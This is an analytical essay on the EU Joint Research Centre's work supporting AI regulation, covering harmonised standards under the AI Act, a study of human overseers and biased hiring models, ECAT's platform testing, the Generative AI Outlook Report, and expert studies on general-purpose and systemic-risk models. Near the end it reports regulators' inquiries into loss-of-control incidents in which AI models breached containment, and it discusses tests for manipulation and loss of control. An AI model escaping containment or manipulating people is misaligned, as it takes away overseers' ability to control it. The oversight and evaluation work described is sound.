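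Imagine a retailer that builds its own software to screen job applications. All the numbers here are invented. Each year 2,000 suitable men and 2,000 suitable women apply for 300 posts. The software wrongly rejects 10% of the suitable men and 20% of the suitable women:

- Suitable men rejected: 2,000 × 10% = 200
- Suitable women rejected: 2,000 × 20% = 400

The retailer still has 3,400 suitable people to choose from, so it can meet its objective of filling 300 posts. Its main worry is a discrimination case. If it puts the chance of one at 1% a year and the cost at €1 million, the expected loss is €10,000 a year, while fixing the software would cost €50,000. A manager who considers only the company's objectives could record the risk, accept it and leave the software unfixed, and might still complete all the paperwork correctly.

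Under the AI Act, the analysis starts with the 400 women, who have lost a chance of work at twice the rate of equally suitable men. The retailer's low legal costs do not help them. The company has to identify this harm, reduce it and show by testing that the remedy works. The law allows some risk to remain, but the company has to judge whether that risk is acceptable by its effect on the applicants.

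An organisation-centred standard would protect applicants if the company made fairness one of its objectives. But a harmonised standard gives legal protection to every company that follows it, including those that never chose fairness as an objective.

The Commission applied the same reasoning to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. It told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system, and had ruled the standard unsuitable for the AI Act's requirement on quality management. At the JRC, Soler Garrido and his co-authors had already judged the standard out of line with the law's objectives, though they noted that some of its clauses could be reused.

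### Do human overseers correct a biased system?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and override them. Oversight can protect a job applicant only if the overseer recognises a discriminatory recommendation and is willing to reject it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether overseers do this in a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

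The EU Policy Lab ran the study. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), describes the lab as a JRC unit in Brussels for foresight, design and behavioural insights, which puts it outside Campolongo's digital directorate. Three of Alexia Gaudeul's four co-authors, Vasiliki Charisi, Isabelle Hupont and Marina Escobar-Planas, have also published with Gómez.

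In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To simulate job performance, each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. For the lending scenario, each received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and then decided how much to give back. They repaid 108 on average.

The researchers trained models on the results to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 92% to 85%. This is a rather weak kind of fairness, because the remaining attributes can be correlated with the missing ones, as HUMAINT had found in the Catalan data. The team had first tried software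 for correcting bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.

In the summer of 2023, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a fair model and some had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done the sums or how much that person had repaid. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

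| Help from AI | Professionals | Gender bias in choices | Nationality bias in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Against men | Against Italians |
| Fair model | 474 | Disappeared | Not reduced |
| Generic model | 477 | Against women | Against Italians |

The professionals didn't follow either model very closely, and they were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. When a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. The generic model still had enough influence to turn a bias against men into a bias against women, since small effects on each decision can change the overall result even if no one follows the model blindly.

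The professionals' own preferences also influenced their decisions, about equally with or without AI. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

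Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and a recruiter would know more than six facts about each candidate. The participants also doubted that an AI could rate an interview. However, the researchers had warned them about the generic model's bias, which should have made that bias easier to resist than a hidden one in a commercial product.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight "alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination". The experiment shows that a company can't satisfy the purpose of Article 14 just by giving a person permission to disagree with the system. Trained overseers with clear rules and regular feedback weren't tested, so the result doesn't mean that oversight is useless. A good standard would require the company to test the person and the system together, and then monitor the resulting decisions. The 2024 policy brief also recommends testing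 oversight, with people involved in the tests where necessary.

### Late standards and a later deadline

The Commission's original deadline for the standards was 30 April 2025, according to Skadden. The committee missed it by a wide margin. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act.

The first harmonised standard was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It is the committee's European replacement for ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission had turned down for quality management. But quality management is only one of the ten areas, so following EN 18286 gives a company no presumption that its data or human oversight meet the Act's requirements.

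According to the 2024 brief, the early delays arose because it was hard to agree on which new standards were needed and what they should cover. JTC 21 works by consensus among people with very different interests, and it had 37 standardisation activities under way by then. The law was also still changing when the work began, as the Commission made its first request a year before the AI Act was final. The February 2025 review found basic problems only two months before the deadline.

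The JRC's advice probably added to the delay, because JTC 21 would have finished sooner if it had simply adopted the ISO and IEC texts. But companies would then have had legal cover for managing the wrong risks, which seems worse than a late standard.

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. The Commission considered issuing guidance to fill the gap, but had no plans to write "common specifications", the substitute rules that the AI Act allows it to adopt. The EU eventually changed the dates, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June.

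The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postpones the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The deadline for other high-risk systems is August 2028. The requirements on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same, and the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) also gives 2028 as the year when the whole law will apply.

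### Who should write the rules?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, and make the minutes and working documents public.

The European Commission replied that standards need technical expertise, much of it in industry, and that companies are their main users. If it applied the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. It also pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and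 the European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness.

These are reasonable points, but the headcount is weak evidence. The results are on a platform that requires a login, the official membership list doesn't give professional affiliations, and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. The headcount also shows little about who has time to write the drafts. The EU pays groups to take part, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions. That money has to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards, not just AI.

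The Commission defended the secrecy of the drafts by arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied, and in April she asked for a meeting on whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records a decision on 25 November that there had been no maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked for improvements.

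The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raises a more basic objection, which better membership rules would not answer. It argues that the AI Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to organisations meant to settle technical ones. The European Ombudsman also acknowledged, in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, that the standards bodies would have to use discretion in protecting fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice, a more modest role than deciding what people's rights require.

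The Commission answers that elected legislators have already set the requirements, and that it checks every standard against them before citing it. A further defence is that the JRC's brief calls for standards that govern how a company makes and tests its choices without fixing every threshold. This works well enough for keeping logs but less well for discrimination, where HUMAINT's juvenile justice study had shown that different measures of fairness can conflict. Engineers make a political decision if they write one measure into a standard. If they leave the choice open, they pass that decision to the company, which may choose the measure on which its product looks best. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that a separate benchmarking institute could take up the questions that JTC 21 avoids. JRC scientists could supply much of the evidence for such work, but they can't determine scientifically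 how much unequal treatment the law should tolerate.

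## Platform algorithms, generative AI and general-purpose models, from 2023

### Testing platforms from Seville

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) deals with systems that hundreds of millions of people already use, whereas the standards work deals mainly with products before they reach the market. ECAT opened in Seville in April 2023, the same month the Commission named the first "very large" platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission has to judge whether each company has properly assessed and reduced the risks of its service. Its lawyers can't do that from the company's own description of its software, so they need people who can test it.

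The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (2026) still listed Alberto Pena Fernández as head of unit on 31 August. Yves Punie was his deputy in about 2024, according to an undated news item from the Centre, but may have moved since.

ECAT inspects algorithms for DSA cases, runs technical tests, and advises on how regulators and researchers can access data. Some of the evidence has to come from inside the company, and the DSA allows the Commission to order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain how they work. Researchers can also test a platform from outside by observing what it shows to different accounts.

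Suppose researchers create 200 accounts for fictional 14-year-olds on a video app. Half watch every diet video to the end, and the other half skip them. After a week, diet videos make up 30% of what the first group sees and 5% of what the second group sees. These numbers are invented, but a result like that would show that the algorithm reacts strongly to what a child watches. It wouldn't show whether the videos harm real children, or how many of them behave like the first group, which only the company's own data could reveal. Even with all of that evidence, someone would still have to make a legal judgement about whether the company had done enough about the risk.

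Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) describe the supervision of very large platforms as the Commission's "exclusive" role, to which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) contributes expertise. In practice, DG CNECT runs the cases, and ECAT can't open investigations or impose fines. Because the Commission issues the final decision in its own name, outsiders will usually find it hard to tell how much a case depended on ECAT's tests.

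A platform could object that the people who tested its algorithm work for the institution that would fine it. ECAT also cooperates with industry in its research, so a critic of the platforms might worry that it is too close to them. The DSA offers some protection against both problems by requiring independent audits of the platforms' risk assessments and giving outside researchers a way to examine the companies' data. A company can also challenge a decision in the EU courts. But these checks apply to the platforms and the Commission's decisions, and they don't make ECAT itself independent. Publishing ECAT's test methods would help more, because other researchers could then try to repeat the results.

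The centre's second job is longer-term research on how algorithms affect society. Arianna Sala, one of its scientists, has presented an "umbrella review", a review of existing reviews, on social media and teenagers' mental health. Such research can show enforcers which risks deserve attention, but it can't establish what a particular platform did.

### The Generative AI Outlook Report

Generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content, is relevant to both the DSA and the AI Act. The JRC's main survey of the subject is the *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025). The JRC scheduled its launch for 13 June 2025 at the Commission's headquarters in Brussels. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *GenAI* (2025) describes it as the JRC's first outlook on the technology.

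Elena Navajas Cawood, Michele Vespe, Alexander Kotsev and René van Bavel edited the report, which has more than 70 authors, including Emilia Gómez and Josep Soler Garrido. Zaharieva opens her foreword by asking whether readers can tell if generative AI wrote it. The editors used GPT@JRC, a platform that runs language models in the JRC's own data centre, to help combine the contributions and make the style more consistent.

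The report covers technology, the economy, society and law, with separate chapters on healthcare, education, science, cybersecurity and the public sector. It finds that Europe is strong in research, second to China in publications on generative AI, but weak in patents and venture capital. It predicts large productivity gains but warns of disinformation, bias, job losses and excessive reliance on AI. It recommends that policymakers encourage "judicious" adoption, especially in education and healthcare, so that people don't lose the skills they would need if the systems failed.

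It recommends investing in European start-ups and computing, training workers, developing standard ways to evaluate models, prioritising open-source models, and continuing to monitor new developments. Most of this is hard to disagree with. The summary doesn't rank these aims or say which should be cut back when money is short, possibly in part because a dozen other Commission departments commented on the text.

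#### What the 7% counts

The report is the source of a widely quoted comparison. The European Commission's *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* puts the EU's share of the world's generative AI "activities" at 7%, China's at 60% and the United States' at 12%. But in the report these are shares of "players", meaning organisations that do research on generative AI, file patents on it or have a related business.

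The JRC found more than 72,000 players between 2009 and 2024, using its own dataset on the digital economy. Together they had more than 149,000 activities, meaning publications, patents, and business and investment activities, or about two each. The percentages therefore work out at roughly 5,000 organisations in the EU, 43,000 in China and 8,600 in the United States. (The report's chart gives the United States 11%, not 12%.)

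Under this definition, OpenAI counts as one player, and so does a university that has published a single paper on generating images. The count doesn't measure how good an organisation's models are, how many people use them or how much computing power it has. It also goes back to 2009, long before the methods behind today's chatbots existed. Abendroth Dias and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they describe the United States as the centre of commercial innovation despite its much smaller share of players.

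| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations, 2009–2024 | 7% | 12% | 60% |
| First patent filings, 2009–2023 | 2% | 6–7% | 80% |
| Machines in a list of 500 AI supercomputers | About 50 | 134 | Just over 200 |

The last row has the same weakness as the first. China has the most machines, but the American ones have far more computing power. One of them, xAI's Colossus, had up to 200,000 AI chips, compared with 122,000 in all the EU machines on the list. Chips and money are better indicators of whether Europe can train a leading model than the 7% figure, which is more useful for showing how widely research and business activity has spread.

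#### What has dated

The report's pages on technology have become outdated fastest. In 2025 it described advanced reasoning and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, as emerging trends. Agents are now ordinary commercial products. Its timeline of media coverage includes researchers' doubts, from October 2024, about whether language models could reason mathematically, but AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

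The report also warned that developers had already used much of the public text on the web, and that models can deteriorate if they train repeatedly on AI-generated material. This deterioration is real, but it hasn't stopped rapid progress. The report overstated the size of the largest models, putting them at "hundreds of trillions" of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. The largest sizes that developers had disclosed at the time were about a hundred times smaller.

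The section on evaluation has lasted better. It pointed out that developers can tailor models to well-known benchmarks, and that a test which finds no danger doesn't prove that a model is safe. It also predicted a growing need for "super-human evaluation", since comparing a model with people reveals little once the model far outperforms them. That need has arrived sooner than readers in 2025 might have expected.

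Later JRC publications cover narrower subjects. *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews, found civil servants using generative AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance problems, often before their employers had a strategy. The interviews describe how people work in the administrations studied, but can't establish how common each use is across Europe.

The Outlook Report's chapter on science predicted that AI would speed up research and give more people access to scientific tools, but also reinforce ideas that already dominate a field. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) examined what AI models for molecular and cellular biology can do, what infrastructure they need and how ready they are for practical use. Their dataset contains 480 models, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models*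 (2026). They call for developers to report their methods openly and for validation that makes results on AI-designed molecules reproducible and comparable. Validation is a sensible priority because a molecule that looks promising on a computer may not work in a cell.

### Technical advice on general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. They are stricter for models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable or widely used models. The law leaves several technical questions open, including how general a model has to be to count as general-purpose, and the AI Office needed workable definitions before it could enforce the duties.

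The JRC began an internal study of these questions after the Parliament and the member states agreed on the law in December 2023. Its main conclusion was that more research was needed. From September 2024 to June 2025 the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The Joint Research Centre (2025) published their six studies on 14 October, three months after the Commission had issued its guidelines on the same duties. The JRC says the experts' work informed those guidelines, but doesn't identify any passage that came from it.

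Gómez and her JRC colleague David Fernández Llorca edited the collection. Besides the usual disclaimer, they state that the conclusions are the outside experts' opinions, not their own, so quoting these studies as JRC policy would be wrong.

#### How general is general-purpose?

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities that draws on HUMAINT's 2021 study of occupations. Two of the four authors, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and José Hernández-Orallo, had worked on that study too. To keep testing affordable, they reduce the list to four areas:

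- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Their method grades each test question by how much of an ability it demands. Evaluators then find the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that solves nearly all questions at level 3, half at level 4 and few at level 5 has an ability of 4. They repeat this for each area and average the results. A model counts as general-purpose if its average reaches a threshold.

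| Model | Average ability | Passes at 3.5? | Passes at 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The authors leave the choice of threshold to the authorities, but suggest that 4.0 fits what experts would intuitively call general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, though its average in their own results is just under 4.0. A LLaMA model with 405 billion parameters also falls short, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion passes. A preamble to the AI Act suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained in the usual way on a large amount of data. The smallest LLaMA model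 could qualify on that basis, though it scores only 1.61.

The method measures ability more directly than a parameter count, but it would be awkward as a legal test. Providers would have to test their models on a large set of questions, and a small change in the threshold could decide whether the law applies to them. The leading models of 2026 would exceed any of these thresholds, so the choice matters mostly for smaller models and their makers.

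The Commission's guidelines take a simpler approach, based mainly on how much computation was used to train the model and whether it can generate content such as text or images. Developers can estimate the computation before training is finished, which helps them find out what their duties are.

#### When does a modified model become a new one?

Many companies adapt an existing model instead of training their own. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that the AI Act doesn't settle who is then responsible for compliance. It also sets out the Commission's rule of thumb that a modification can create a new model if it uses a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴, so an adaptation that uses 10²¹ is a thousand times below it.

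The same group of experts studied how much a modification changes what a model does. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, prefer to compare the two versions' abilities, measured in the way just described. Another option is to check how often the versions get the same questions right or wrong. Some agreement will occur by chance, so evaluators have to correct for it:

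κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If both versions answer 80% of questions correctly, chance alone would make them both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, for an expected agreement of 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, then κ is 0.22 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69. A score of 1 would mean they always succeed and fail on the same questions. The experts discuss a refined version of κ that also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. The result still depends heavily on the benchmark, so they prefer the comparison of abilities.

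Both methods require extensive testing, so the study also considers signs of change that are easier to measure, such as the money, data or computing used for a modification. It finds no established link between any of these and the model's behaviour. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small addition to the model, which takes much less computing than retraining all of it. Removing a skill is also far easier than adding one. The study proposes experiments in which researchers vary one kind of modification at a time, measure how the model's abilities change, and then set a limit based on the results.

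The one-third rule is easy to apply, but the study doesn't show that a third is the right fraction. A modification that uses little compute could noticeably change a model's behaviour and stay far below the threshold. The rule makes more sense as a way to spare small companies the full set of duties than as a measure of whether a model has become different.

#### Benchmarks for systemic risk

The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Three of the studies examine evidence other than the amount of computation. One, in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, combines scores from many benchmarks into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models, so that regulators can see which are among the most capable. According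 to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, another proposes counting a model's users, because a mistake or bias in a very popular model can affect a whole society.

The third study, Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025), deals with tests for specific dangers. Vanschoren argues that capability and danger are different things, since a model with modest general scores might still help someone build a weapon. Vanschoren therefore recommends that regulators use two triggers, one for capability and one for harmful tendencies, and cover four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI.

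Safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren would first give every model a cheap capability test, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that score above a certain level, show a warning sign or have a sensitive intended use would go on to the full tests. This saves money but weakens the argument for two triggers. A mediocre general model that knew a great deal about dangerous viruses could fall below the first threshold and never be given the biology test. Adding a few questions on weapons to the first stage would reduce that risk.

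The study describes tests for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage, and recommends updating benchmarks every six months. A finding it cites from the evaluation organisation METR shows why frequent updates are needed. The length of task an AI agent can complete was doubling about every seven months. By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

#### Who does what in November 2026

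The JRC develops methods and organises expertise for the AI Office. The Office decides which models the stricter duties cover, and also buys technical work from outside organisations. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is building biological evaluations for the Commission over three years, in a consortium that includes SaferAI and GovAI. SecureBio will supply existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare the models' results with those of human experts. The Commission can run these tests on actual models, whereas the JRC's studies mostly examine which kinds of test the Commission should use.

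The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. The panel advises on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models and can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. It held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked the companies to report every case of a model breaching containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

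At its meeting in Brussels on 23 November, the panel heard about the AI Office's first enforcement actions and discussed its future work, including evaluations and all four risks in Vanschoren's study. The AI Office therefore has a second source of scientific advice on questions that the JRC's experts had already taken up. Unlike the JRC, the panel is not part of the Commission's staff.
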